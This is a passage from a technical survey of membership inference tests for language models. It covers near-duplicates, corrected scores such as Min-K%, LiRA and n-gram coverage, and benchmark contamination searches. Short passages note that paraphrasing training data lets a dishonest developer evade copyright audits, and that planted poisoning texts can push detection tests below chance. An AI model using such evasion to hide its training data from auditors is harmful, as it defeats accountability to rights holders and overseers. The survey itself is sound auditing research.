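Developers routinely remove duplicates before training, but this does not fully solve the problem. Liu and colleagues deleted every near-duplicate with a similarity of 0.8 or more and fine-tuned the models again. The test still flagged 92% of the absent records whose closest match in the training data had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. It even flagged 66% to 71% of the records whose closest matches had been deleted, because looser versions of the same stories remained. A lower similarity cut-off would remove more of these versions, but it would also start to delete documents that merely quote the same source.

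Paraphrases had much less effect. The researchers used another language model to rewrite each record eight times, keeping the facts but almost none of the five-token sequences. Training on the rewrites led the test to flag 10% of the absent records, twice the nominal rate but far below the 88% for natural near-duplicates. This agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding that shared tokens matter more than shared meaning. The result holds only for light training. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for several passes over a set of short news items, paraphrases alone shifted the scores enough for a test to detect their presence with an AUC of 0.89.

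Training on a paraphrase has only a weak effect on tests of the original text. This helps protect a developer from being falsely accused of training on the original, but it also gives a dishonest developer a way to avoid detection. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reports that rewriting training data while preserving its meaning makes membership signals unreliable, with little loss in the model's usefulness. A developer could train on a rewritten version of a whole book, and a test on the book's own sentences might find nothing.

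### What an auditor can still find out

Near-duplicates ruin the test for the exact record because training on them leaves such a clear trace. When the exact record was absent, the scores separated models that had trained on its near-duplicates from models that had not with an AUC of 0.98. The newspaper's lawyers could therefore have good evidence that the developer used some version of the story, but not that it used a particular version.

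Training on the exact record also has a detectable effect beyond that of its near-duplicates. When all the models had trained on the near-duplicates, a test for whether they had also trained on the exact record had an AUC of 0.75. An auditor who set the thresholds using models trained on the same near-duplicates correctly flagged 64% of the records that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 2% of those that were not, a likelihood ratio of about 28.

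This is a property of language modelling, not of neural networks in general. For image classifiers trained on near-duplicates of a picture, the corresponding AUC was 0.52, close to chance. A classifier only has to learn the right label, which a near-duplicate teaches just as well. Because a language model has to predict every token, each further exposure to a sequence can lower its loss. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training GPT-2 on the same news records for two tasks. The AUC for the exact record was 0.53 when the task was to sort the records by topic and 1.00 when it was to predict the next token. On Wikipedia passages, they could often distinguish GPT-2 models trained on a passage nine times from models trained on it eight times.

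An auditor can use this extra trace only if they know the record's near-duplicates. To test how many the auditor must know, the researchers set the threshold on models trained on some of the near-duplicates, then applied it to models trained on all eight.

| Near-duplicates the auditor found, out of 8 | Absent records flagged (nominal 5%) | Members caught | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 99% | 1.4 |
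| 2 | 19% | 84% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6% | 56% | 8.8 |
| 8 | 5% | 50% | 10 |

Finding half of the family was enough in this experiment, but the researchers could search the whole dataset. An outsider would have to search the web for reprints, mirror pages and long quotations of a document, without knowing which of them the developer had collected.

A cautious auditor can instead set the threshold as though every absent record had near-duplicates in the training data. On the news stories, this cut the worst-case false-positive rate from 88% to 5%, but it also cut the share of members detected from 99% to 17% when their families were present and from 34% to zero when they were not. Liu and colleagues conclude that an auditor who cannot rule out near-duplicates should give no verdict on the exact record, report any evidence of exposure to the family, and rely on outside evidence, such as access logs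 or an inspection of the training data, for anything further.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on about 6,000 background passages plus the test records and their families, whereas a document used in pretraining is mixed in with trillions of tokens. Their test was close to perfect on records without relatives, so its strong reaction to near-duplicates is unsurprising. A test that barely detects a document can hardly react strongly to near-duplicates of it.

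Banaei and colleagues inserted documents into the last part of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, and their results allow a rough estimate of how much smaller the problem is there. Their test caught 3.8% of documents seen once, at a 1% false-positive rate. If a near-duplicate counts as at most one exact copy, P₀₁ for a single reprint should be no more than about 3.8%. With π at 10%, the false-positive rate in use then rises only from 1% to about 1.3%. But the test caught 41% of scientific papers with four copies in the data and 79% of those with eight. If each near-duplicate counts as about 0.6 of an exact copy, the detection rate for eight of them falls somewhere between those two figures, and the false-positive rate in use is between 5% and 9%. These detection rates rest on only about 100 papers at each copy count and on a comparison model that no outsider has. Still, they suggest that near-duplicates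 raise the false-positive rate only a little when a text has one reprint and a good deal when it has many, as famous text does.

Banaei and colleagues also found a related problem that involves no copying. Papers they had held out of training became easier for the model to predict, by 0.042 nats per token on average, because the inserted documents included thousands of other scientific papers. That is more than the 0.023 nats a paper gained from being in the training data itself. When they compared collections of 13 held-out papers with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange that were also non-members, a test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more documents does not help, because the shift affects the whole group.

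Another part of the same experiment supports the finding that exact wording leaves its own trace. The researchers took edited versions of Wikipedia pages whose originals were already in the training data, and added half of these versions to the training data. Training on an edited version once lowered its loss by 0.018 nats per token, about the same as for Wikipedia pages the model had never seen in any form. With the nearly identical comparison model, the test separated the inserted versions from the held-out ones with an AUC of 0.950. At a 1% false-positive rate it caught 17.7% of the inserted versions, so it missed most of them even under these conditions.

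### Counting near-duplicates as members

If tests respond to the family, one answer is to change what membership means. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this proposal. Given a measure of distance between texts and a radius r, a text x counts as a member if the training data contains any text within distance r of x. A radius of zero gives the ordinary definition. The distance might be the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, the difference in meaning as measured by another model, or whether the texts share a run of some number of tokens.

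The looser definition is reasonable because it matches what the scores can detect, and because in some disputes the source of the text does not matter. A leaked medical record harms the patient even if it was reworded. Training on a benchmark question makes the benchmark score unreliable, whether the question came from the benchmark's own site or a blog post.

It is hard to choose the radius within which two texts count as neighbours. If any shared seven-word run were enough, nearly every Wikipedia article that Duan and colleagues used as a non-member would probably become a member, since on average a third of such an article's seven-word runs occurred in the training data. A stricter rule avoids this, but a training text just outside the radius can still lower the loss almost as much as one just inside it. Data poisoning can exploit this mismatch. In fine-tuned models, Mangaokar and colleagues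 planted texts that pushed the tests' AUC below chance under nearly all the looser definitions of membership they tried.

The looser definition does not help the newspaper either. Under it, the newspaper's page counts as a member if the developer trained on another paper's version of the story. A positive result would then be correct, but the lawyers still would not know whether the developer used their client's page.

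## Scores that try to correct for predictable text

A text can have a low loss because the model trained on a near-duplicate, or because any good model would predict it well. Researchers have proposed many scores that try to correct for the second cause. Most of them compare the text's loss with an estimate of how hard the text would be to predict for a model that had not trained on it. The estimate can come from a file compressor, a second language model, altered copies of the text, or a count of how common its words are. A compressor has no information about which lines are famous, so it cannot account for their low loss. A second language model has usually trained on the famous lines too, so it can underestimate how hard they would be for a model that had not.

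### What a ranking by perplexity finds

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to recover training text from GPT-2 without knowing in advance what to look for. The researchers generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens with the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and sorted them by perplexity. The samples with the lowest perplexity included the complete MIT licence, which programmers paste into their projects, and the user guidelines of a streaming site called Vaughn Live, which turned up several hundred times. Most of the low-perplexity samples that did not come from the training data were repeated phrases such as "I love you. I love you", because language models wrongly give repetition a high probability.

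GPT-2 also counted from 1 to 100 with high probability. Carlini and colleagues called cases like this trivial memorization. The model did learn the sequence from its training data, but the sequence is so common that reproducing it doesn't show whether any particular document was in that data.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" defined k-eidetic memorization, named after the term for photographic memory, to separate memorization of common text from more worrying cases. A string is extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. It is k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and appears in at most k training documents. The definition counts documents, so a string that appears 300 times on one page and nowhere else has k = 1. The MIT licence, which occurs thousands of times, meets the definition only for a very large k. GPT-2 also reproduced a random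 36-character identifier that appeared in a single training document, which is memorization with k = 1.

Any claim about a string's source depends on k. Extracting a string with k = 1 identifies the document it came from, but extracting a line of scripture with k in the thousands does not. But k is a property of the training data, and it cannot be determined from any score computed from the model. Carlini and colleagues got their counts by asking the creators of GPT-2 to search the data.

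### Compressors, smaller models and lower case

They then tried to filter out the licences and loops by comparing GPT-2's perplexity with another measure of how surprising the text is. For each of the four scores below, a lower value means the text is more likely to have been memorized.

| Score | Formula | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| zlib | loss ÷ size of the text in bits after compression | Discount repetition and simple patterns |
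| Smaller model | loss under the largest GPT-2 ÷ loss under a smaller GPT-2 | Discount whatever a model with less capacity to memorize also predicts well |
| Lowercase | perplexity of the text ÷ perplexity of the same text in lower case | Find text whose memorized form has unusual capitals |
| Sliding window | lowest perplexity of any 50-token stretch | Find a memorized passage surrounded by harder text |

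zlib shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with short pointers to earlier copies. "I love you" repeated fifty times shrinks to almost nothing, so dividing by that size produces a large ratio and removes the text from the top of the list. The opening of the twenty-third psalm contains little repetition and compresses about as well as other prose of its length, so its ratio stays low, as does that of a stock business letter.

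The sliding window makes famous quotations easier to find, because a 50-token quotation is enough to give an otherwise hard-to-predict page a low score. It does not discount any text for being predictable.

Carlini and colleagues tested the scores on samples that GPT-2 generated in three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with more randomness in the first 20 tokens, and from the first few words of real web pages. For each pairing of score and method, they picked 100 of the score's 1,000 top-ranked samples, searched for them online by hand, and checked them against the training data. The table gives the share of each hundred that were memorized.

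| Score | Empty prompt | More randomness | Web-page prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9% | 3% | 39% |
| Sliding window | 33% | 28% | 58% |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Medium | 38% | 33% | 45% |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Small | 41% | 42% | 58% |
| Lowercase | 53% | 22% | 60% |
| zlib | 59% | 46% | 67% |

By this count zlib was the best score, but it mostly found text with many copies, such as news headlines, licences and strings repeated on forums. Of its 172 distinct finds, 31 were licences or similar notices and only one was a random-looking string, compared with 13 for the ratio to GPT-2 Small and 10 for the ratio to GPT-2 Medium. A correction can therefore raise precision without finding rarer text.

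Ranking by the ratio to GPT-2 Small still turned up 14 religious passages and 12 licences. One reason may be that a ratio ignores the size of the losses. If the large model has a loss of 0.02 on a passage of scripture and the small one has a loss of 0.10, the ratio is 0.2, the same as for an obscure passage with losses of 0.8 and 4.0. The scripture is very easy for both models to predict, yet the ratio makes it look as suspicious as the obscure passage. Subtracting the losses would separate the two, giving 0.08 for the scripture and 3.2 for the obscure passage.

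The experiment used text the model itself had written, so it shows how well each score sorts such text, but not how often the score would wrongly flag a document someone submits for testing.

### Reading the hardest tokens

Another approach is to ignore the easy tokens. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed Min-K%, based on the idea that unseen text usually contains a few words the model did not expect, while training text contains fewer of them. The tester computes the loss of every token, keeps the k% of tokens with the highest loss, and averages those:

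Min-K% = average loss of the hardest k% of tokens

A text counts as a member if this average is low. Shi and colleagues set k to 20 after trying values from 10 to 50.

Min-K% does not solve the problem, as the invented diary line and bedtime story from the first section show. Both have five tokens, so the hardest 20% is one token. In the diary line, "The ship left at dawn", which is a member, that token is "ship", with a loss of 4.61. In the story, "Once upon a time there", which is a non-member, it is "Once", with a loss of 3.91. Because the story's loss is lower, Min-K% still rates it as the more likely member. Min-K% should do better on a textbook page that surrounds the twenty-third psalm with new commentary, because most of the hardest tokens will come from the commentary. Shi and colleagues did not test this case.

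"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a benchmark built from Wikipedia pages about events. Members are pages from before 2017, and non-members are pages created in 2023 or later. The table shows the average AUC over five models.

| Score | Average AUC on WikiMIA |
|---|---|
| Min-K% | 0.72 |
| Loss | 0.67 |
| Smaller model | 0.66 |
| zlib | 0.65 |
| Altered copies of the text | 0.65 |
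| Lowercase | 0.61 |

All the older corrections did slightly worse than the uncorrected loss. Even the 0.72 partly reflects the dates, because text about events after a model's training is harder for it to predict, regardless of which documents it trained on. Duan and colleagues took training and non-training texts from the same sources and found such scores close to chance.

Shi and colleagues also used Min-K% to look for copyrighted books in the training data of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They set the threshold by comparing 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized with 50 books first published in 2023, and got an AUC of 0.88. They then applied the threshold to 100 other books from Books3, a collection of copyrighted books in the Pile, and it flagged more than half of the excerpts in nearly 90 of them. They call this strong evidence that GPT-3 trained on the collection. That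 may be true, but their controls cannot establish it, because the known members were all memorized books and the non-members were all new. The claim depends on how often the threshold flags older, moderately well-known books that were not in the training data, and nobody measured that false-positive rate.

A later variant, Min-K%++, also takes into account how certain the model is at each position. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the formula for a single token:

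token score = (ln p − μ) / σ

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The final score is the average over the k% of tokens with the lowest scores, and a higher value suggests that the text was in the training data.

If the model gives the actual word a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01, the token score is only 0.10, because almost any text would have that word there. If the actual word gets 0.2 and 800 alternatives get 0.001 each, the token score is 2.0, because the model gave this word much more probability than hundreds of others that might have fitted. Loss ranks the two cases in the opposite order, at 0.01 and 1.61 nats, because a lower loss is taken as stronger evidence that the text was in the training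 data.

This removes most of the credit for obvious words, but famous lines and stock formulas would probably still rank at the top as likely training text, above ordinary new paragraphs. If the model is nearly certain of every word in a line, even the line's lowest token scores are close to zero. New prose usually contains words the model did not expect, and in the two-word example the word with a probability of 0.01 would score about −10. This ranking is an inference from the formula, since the published tests do not report famous lines separately.

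Results for Min-K%++ are uneven. On WikiMIA its AUC was 0.838 for Llama-13B, against 0.715 for Min-K%, but on two other models it was slightly worse or about the same. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) found that plain loss did better than Min-K%++ in all nine combinations of fine-tuned model and dataset where they compared the two.

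### Discounting common words

*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) corrects for word frequency directly because Min-K% is weak on plain prose. Its example compares an unseen text made of common words such as "boys" and "great" with a training text that contains "erudite" and "conundrum". Min-K% ranks the unseen text as more likely to have been in the training data, because even the hardest words in it are easy to predict.

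Their method takes the model's probability for each token and weights it by how rare the token is in a large public corpus:

token score = −(probability from the model) × ln(frequency in the corpus)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of two words. If "the" makes up 5% of the corpus, its score is 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7. If "conundrum" makes up one millionth, its score is 0.9 × 13.8 = 12.4. The same confidence counts more than four times as much for the rare word. The method then caps each token's score at a fixed maximum and averages the scores, counting only the first occurrence of each token because models predict repeated words more easily. It classifies a text as training data if the average is above a threshold.

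The correction works on single words, but a passage is famous as a sequence of words. "Shepherd" is fairly rare, but after "The Lord is my" it is nearly certain. The method would give the model extra credit for confidently predicting a rare word, although every model trained on web text can do the same. A stock formula should lose some of its advantage because its words are common. A memorized rare string should score very high because the model is confident about tokens that hardly ever occur. None of these three effects has been measured directly.

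The score's measured gains are moderate, and the members and non-members again come from different dates. On excerpts from books, its AUC for GPT-3 was 0.725, against 0.639 for Min-K% and 0.635 for perplexity. On a new benchmark of Chinese patents, its AUC for one model was 0.699, against 0.643 for Min-K% and 0.608 for perplexity. On Wikipedia pages, it did about as well as Min-K%.

The score depends heavily on the cap, which worked best at 10 on the books and 0.01 on the patents. With a cap of 0.01, "the" reaches the maximum once its probability passes about 0.3%, and "conundrum" at less than 0.1%. The score then mostly measures how many words were not big surprises, much as Min-K% does, and no longer distinguishes a famous line from a merely unsurprising one. Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.01 in practice but say that choosing the value is an open question. A tester without known members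 cannot tune the cap.

### Comparing a text with altered copies

Neighbourhood comparison takes its baseline from the text itself. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, generate many slightly altered versions of a text, called neighbours, and compare the losses:

neighbour score = loss of the text − average loss of its neighbours

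A strongly negative score suggests that the text was in the training data. The method makes the neighbours with BERT, a model that fills in missing words, by finding the 100 best single-word replacements. Hiding a word completely might turn "The movie was great" into "The movie was bad", so the method leaves the original word in place and randomly blanks out 70% of the numbers that represent it inside BERT. This keeps the replacements close in meaning.

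The method assumes that the neighbours would be about as likely as the original for any model that had not trained on it. The gap in loss between Nik Khah's one-word edits and their originals is evidence against this, since that gap did not look like the result of memorization. BERT's replacements may fit their sentences better than Nik Khah's, which would make the gap smaller. But any replacement in a famous line breaks the sequence the model predicts. "The Lord is my guide" is an ordinary sentence, but a model that has seen the psalm thousands of times will give "guide" a low probability.

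A famous line should therefore get one of the most suspicious neighbour scores, so the correction strengthens the effect it is supposed to remove. The same is true to a lesser degree of stock phrases, since "do not hesitate to telephone us" is less predictable than the usual wording.

Mattern and colleagues tested the method on versions of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on news summaries, tweets or Wikipedia text. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 8.3% of the members among the news summaries, compared with 3.5% for the loss alone. On Wikipedia text it identified 2.3%, compared with 1.1%. In both cases it still missed more than 90% of members.

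### When the reference model has trained on the same text

A reference model gives the most direct estimate of how hard a text is to predict. In the simplest version, the tester subtracts the reference model's loss on the text from the tested model's loss, or divides one by the other as Carlini and colleagues did. If both losses are low, the text is probably just easy to predict, but if only the tested model's loss is low, the text may be in its training data.

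The table covers three texts of about 50 tokens each, with invented numbers. The psalm is the opening of the twenty-third psalm as a textbook reprints it, and the question is whether the developer trained on the textbook. The notice is a privacy notice that a lawyer wrote this morning in standard language. The contact details are a name, an address and a phone number that one obscure website repeats on every page, and the developer trained on that website.

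| Invented numbers | Psalm | New notice | Contact details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under the tested model (score 1) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Compressed size in bits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Loss under a smaller reference model | 0.30 | 1.05 | 3.20 |
| Average loss of the neighbours | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| zlib ratio, per 1,000 bits (score 2) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Ratio to the smaller model (score 3) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
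| Neighbour score (score 4) | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.80 |

On all four scores, a lower number suggests membership. An ordinary new sentence might have a loss of 3.5, so almost any threshold on loss would flag all three texts, including the notice. The zlib ratio and the neighbour score both rank the psalm as the most suspicious text. Only the ratio to the smaller model ranks the contact details first, and by a wide margin. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags only the contact details.

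The psalm's score would be almost the same whether or not the developer had trained on the textbook, because the thousands of other copies already account for nearly all of the low loss in both the developer's model and the reference model. The subtraction that prevents a false accusation if the developer did not use the textbook therefore also causes a missed detection if the developer did.

If the tester found a reference model that had never trained on the psalm, the psalm would have a high loss under that model, the ratio would be low, and the score would flag the textbook whether or not the developer used it. The score doesn't correct for a text's fame unless the reference model has trained on the text, but that training also hides the evidence. The tester often doesn't know whether the reference model has trained on the text. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surprising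 Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* that it is hard to find out whether a reference model has memorized the text itself.

Their results seem to include a measured case of this cancellation. They tested the TÜLU models, which researchers had fine-tuned on a public mixture of instructions. On the 30B model, plain loss separated the fine-tuning examples from similar unused ones with an AUC of 0.87, and subtracting a reference model's loss reduced that to 0.54. On the 65B model, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The reference was apparently the 7B model of the same family, since that is the only size without a reference score. The fine-tuning examples are not famous texts, but the cause is the same, because the 7B model had also trained on them.

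On other data, reference models helped or hurt depending on the model being tested. Zhang and colleagues found that on Chinese patents, a smaller reference model raised the AUC from 0.608 to 0.657 for one model and lowered it from 0.599 to 0.565 for another. Mattern and colleagues found that on news summaries, plain loss identified 3.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A reference trained on other summaries from the same collection raised this to 18.9%, but references trained on other news data identified less than 5%. A good reference needs training data very close to the tested model's, which nobody outside the company has if that data is secret.

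The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, which Liu and colleagues ran on the syndicated news stories, is the most careful version of the idea, with many reference models instead of one. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes the steps. The tester computes the score of the text under every reference model and fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the text and another to the scores from models that did not. The result is the ratio between the heights of the two curves at the tested model's score:

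likelihood ratio = height of the "trained on it" curve ÷ height of the "not trained on it" curve

Each text gets its own pair of curves, so an easy text must meet a stricter standard than a hard one. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also describes a version that takes less computation because it trains only models without the text. This version calls the text a member if those models would very rarely produce a score as extreme as the tested model's.

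Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the psalm has an average loss of 0.20 in models trained on the textbook and 0.21 in models that were not, and that the losses in both groups vary by about 0.03. A tested model with a loss of 0.20 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. If the contact details have an average loss of 0.80 in models trained on the website and 3.20 in models that were not, varying by 0.40, a loss of 0.80 gives a ratio of more than 60 million. Under LiRA, the psalm correctly counts as almost no evidence about the textbook, so testing the psalm would not detect a developer who did use the textbook.

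This works only if the reference models trained on the other copies of the psalm. If their data left those copies out, the "not trained on it" curve would be at a much higher loss, and the test would wrongly identify the textbook as a member with high confidence. The syndicated news stories in the previous section caused the same error. LiRA is also impractical for most testers, and even Hayes and colleagues used it only on models of up to 1 billion parameters.

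Reference models work best when the tester has the exact model from before the disputed training, as with fine-tuned models whose original version is public. Ilić and colleagues rely on this in their method, EZ-MIA. Training changes a token's probability most where the probability was low, so they look only at error positions, where the fine-tuned model's first guess was wrong. They compare the log-probability of the correct token at each error position before and after fine-tuning, then divide the sum of the increases (P) by the sum of the decreases (N). A ratio well above 1 suggests that fine-tuning raised the probabilities of the text's tokens.

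In a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the correct token moved up the model's ranking at 69% of the positions the model got wrong in members (texts used for fine-tuning) and 52% of those in non-members. At other positions, it moved up 32% of the time in members and 28% in non-members, so most of the signal was at the errors. The score identified 66% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. On another dataset, the share identified fell from 83% to 1.5% when the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, a lighter method.

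EZ-MIA should be safer than most scores on famous text, because the original model already predicts such text well and fine-tuning can change little. But a famous line has few error positions, so the score depends on a few tokens and may vary widely. If the fine-tuned model has memorized a short string perfectly, there are no error positions and the score is undefined. These points are inferences, but the paper does report that false positives tended to be short texts on which the original model did unusually badly. They averaged 94 tokens, against 363 for all non-members. The method has no results for pretraining, where Ilić and colleagues say that the signal is much weaker. A tester who suspects that a company pretrained on a book has no earlier version of the model, from before it was trained on the book, to compare with.

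### Scores based on continuations

Companies often give access only to a model's text and not to its probabilities, which rules out every score so far. N-gram coverage, the method of Hallinan and colleagues, needs only text. The tester gives the model the first half of a document, collects 50 or 100 continuations, and compares each of them with the real second half:

coverage = share of the real ending's words that lie in a run of at least L words also found in the continuation

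If the real ending is "in a green valley by the sea" and the model writes "in a green field by the sea", with L = 3 the two matching runs cover six of the seven words, for a coverage of 0.86. The tester keeps the highest coverage from all the continuations and calls the text a member if that coverage exceeds a threshold.

Hallinan and colleagues take the maximum because they consider a model unlikely to accurately reproduce a text it has not trained on. This assumption fails for famous lines and stock formulas. With 100 attempts, a model has a good chance of completing a new privacy notice in the standard words, and it will also complete a psalm quoted on a textbook page it was not trained on.

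The method looks strong on tests where the members are older than the non-members. For books, it reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.91 on three GPT-3.5 models, but the members were famous literature and the non-members were books published after 2023. With old Wikipedia articles as members and new ones as non-members, it reached 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Hallinan and colleagues then built a harder test that pairs an old version of an article's summary, as the member, with a recent version, as the non-member. The AUC fell to 0.57 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-4o. They interpret this as a sign that newer models resist such tests better. Near-duplicates are another possible explanation, because both models were trained on data up to late 2023 and had probably seen intermediate versions of many of these articles.

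Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, ask whether the model produces a continuation only after its own opening or after almost anything. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", the reason may be that "John Doe" is a common placeholder name. They call a passage memorized only if it meets two conditions:

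P(continuation | its own opening) > m

P(continuation | its own opening) ÷ P(continuation) > n

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the continuation. The second requires the continuation to be much likelier after its own opening than in general. The general probability is estimated by averaging the continuation's probability after each of 5,000 random passages from the training data. The value of n is set for each model using stock phrases such as "Please let me know if you have any questions". This method needs no second model as a reference, which could cancel the signal.

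They applied the metric to the Llama and OPT models. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that the first condition alone would have counted as memorized failed the second. About 40% failed even in a set of passages that each occurred only once in the Pile. To check the metric, they compared it with retraining a small model without each passage, which takes more computation. Across 50 passages, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is good for a substitute that takes less computation but too weak to settle any single case.

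The metric works better than the other scores on short stock formulas, because it uses them to set its threshold, but it works less well on longer boilerplate. A shop's refund terms, which many sites copy word for word, scored high because that wording is likely only after its own opening. Low scores can also be hard to interpret. The lowest-scoring long passages included a scene from a novel and a report of a hockey match, neither of which is a stock phrase.

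A famous line should easily meet both conditions. After "The Lord is my", a model is almost certain to continue with "shepherd", and after 5,000 random passages it will hardly ever write "shepherd; I shall not want". The metric would correctly count the psalm as memorized. The second condition discounts continuations that are common in general, but the psalm's continuation follows the same opening in all of its thousands of copies.

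## Searching training data for benchmark questions

Anyone who can read the training data can search it for a text directly instead of inferring the text's presence from a model's loss. Developers do this mostly to find benchmark questions, so they can delete them before training or report how many remained. Outsiders usually cannot check. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the main models of 30 developers and found that only nine had public training data or published overlap figures.

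Searching is a reliable way to check whether a run of words appears in the training data. Mistakes arise when someone treats a match as a leaked question, although the matching words are only a quotation, a stock phrase or a Wikipedia paragraph that the question contains.

### How n-gram overlap works

Most developers search for benchmark questions using n-gram overlap. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) attributes this to the method's simplicity and the ease of running it on very large corpora. Suppose a history teacher wrote this question this morning: "Lincoln began, 'Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought forth on this continent a new nation.' What year did he mean?" An n-gram search could flag the question as present in the training data, even though it is new, because the quotation is probably there.

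The first step is to normalise the text by putting it in lower case and removing the punctuation, so that small differences in formatting do not hide a match. This leaves 23 words. The second step is to cut the text into every run of n consecutive words. With n = 13, the first run covers words 1 to 13, the second covers words 2 to 14, and so on, for 11 runs in all. The third step is to look up each run in the training data. Four of the 11 runs lie entirely inside the quotation, and any large web corpus will contain them. (In practice, programs often index the benchmark, which is tiny by comparison, and pass the training documents through that index.)

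The last step is to apply a threshold. If a single matching run is enough, the search flags the teacher's question as contaminated, although no model can have trained on it. If 80% of the runs must match, the search doesn't flag it, because only 36% do.

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues ran such a search on the Pile and sorted the matches by kind. NarrativeQA, a benchmark about stories, matched on a line from the end of Charlotte Brontë's *Villette*. A collection of tweets matched on song lyrics, and a set of law school admission questions matched on a standard opening that begins "Which one of the following could be". They also found what they call question leakage, such as an MMLU item about normal subgroups in algebra. But that match could still come from a textbook instead of the benchmark, because the item is a stock false statement that textbooks use as an exercise.

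### The GPT-3 study

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) ran a search that many later developers imitated. Before training GPT-3, largely on web text, they tried to delete every 13-word sequence that also appeared in a benchmark, along with a 200-character window around it. A bug left some of the overlap in place, mainly in long documents such as books, and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore searched again after training and compared GPT-3's scores on the benchmark questions flagged as overlapping with its scores on the rest.

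The second search flagged an item if even one run of words from it also occurred anywhere in the training data. For most benchmarks the run was 8 to 13 words long, depending on the length of the items. The rule was deliberately strict so that the unflagged items would almost certainly be clean. In a quarter of the benchmarks, it flagged more than half of the items.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Score on all items | Score on unflagged items |
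|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC (reading comprehension) | 7,315 of 7,353 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| SQuAD2 (reading comprehension) | 11,136 of 11,873 | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 8,898 of 9,536 | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| WMT16 (German to English translation) | 739 of 2,999 | 43.0 | 40.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 526 of 1,838 | 82.3 | 79.3 |

The first three benchmarks give the model a passage, usually from Wikipedia, and ask questions about it. The search flagged more than 90% of their items. Every match the researchers inspected contained the source passage but not the question and its answer. GPT-3 had trained on the Wikipedia articles, as any model trained on the web would have, but it could not learn the answer to a particular question from them.

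The unflagged items are a poor control, as non-members often are in loss tests. On DROP, the score falls from 36.5 to 29.5 when only unflagged items are counted, but this is weak evidence of contamination because only 638 items remain, and Brown and colleagues think they came from a slightly different kind of text than the rest. On QuAC, the score is ten points higher on the unflagged items, but there are only 38 of them.

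In the translation benchmark, the search flagged a quarter of the items, but each match was in only one language, never a sentence paired with its translation. Most were snippets about news events, which news sites quote and reprint. A model learns nothing about the correct translation from a German sentence alone, though seeing the sentence in training may make it easier to handle.

PIQA was harder to judge. Its test questions came out after OpenAI had assembled the training data, but their writers had borrowed from web pages in that data. GPT-3 did 3 points worse on the unflagged items. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, which suggests that the borrowed items were simply easier. Brown and colleagues could not prove this and marked the result with an asterisk.

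The search also found real contamination. The training data contained 132 puzzles from the Winograd benchmark, though in a different format from the test. Four benchmarks that ask a model to predict Wikipedia text, and one based on children's books, were almost entirely in the training data, so the researchers reported no scores on them. The researchers had to read the matches to tell these cases from false alarms, because the share of flagged items did not distinguish them. SQuAD2 had a higher share than Winograd, even though the researchers found only passages from SQuAD2 but actual puzzles from Winograd.

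### Ignoring phrases that everyone copies

Brown and colleagues had already encountered canonical text in their first clean-up. They initially deleted any training document with a single match, which removed whole books when a Wikipedia article used in a benchmark quoted one line from them. They then cut out only the matching part, and deleted the whole document only if the cuts split it into more than ten pieces. They also ignored any 13-word run that matched more than ten training documents, because most such runs were common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate or similar text that they wanted the model to learn.

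This rule does not flag the teacher's question, because thousands of pages contain the Lincoln quotation. But the number of pages is a poor way to tell a proverb from a leaked question. If a test question has spread to a dozen quiz sites, its 13-word runs also match more than ten documents, so the clean-up leaves every copy in the data. If the question is on only three sites, the clean-up removes every copy. The rule therefore leaves in the questions that the model will train on most often. Because the limit is fixed at ten documents, the rule also exempts more questions as the corpus grows.

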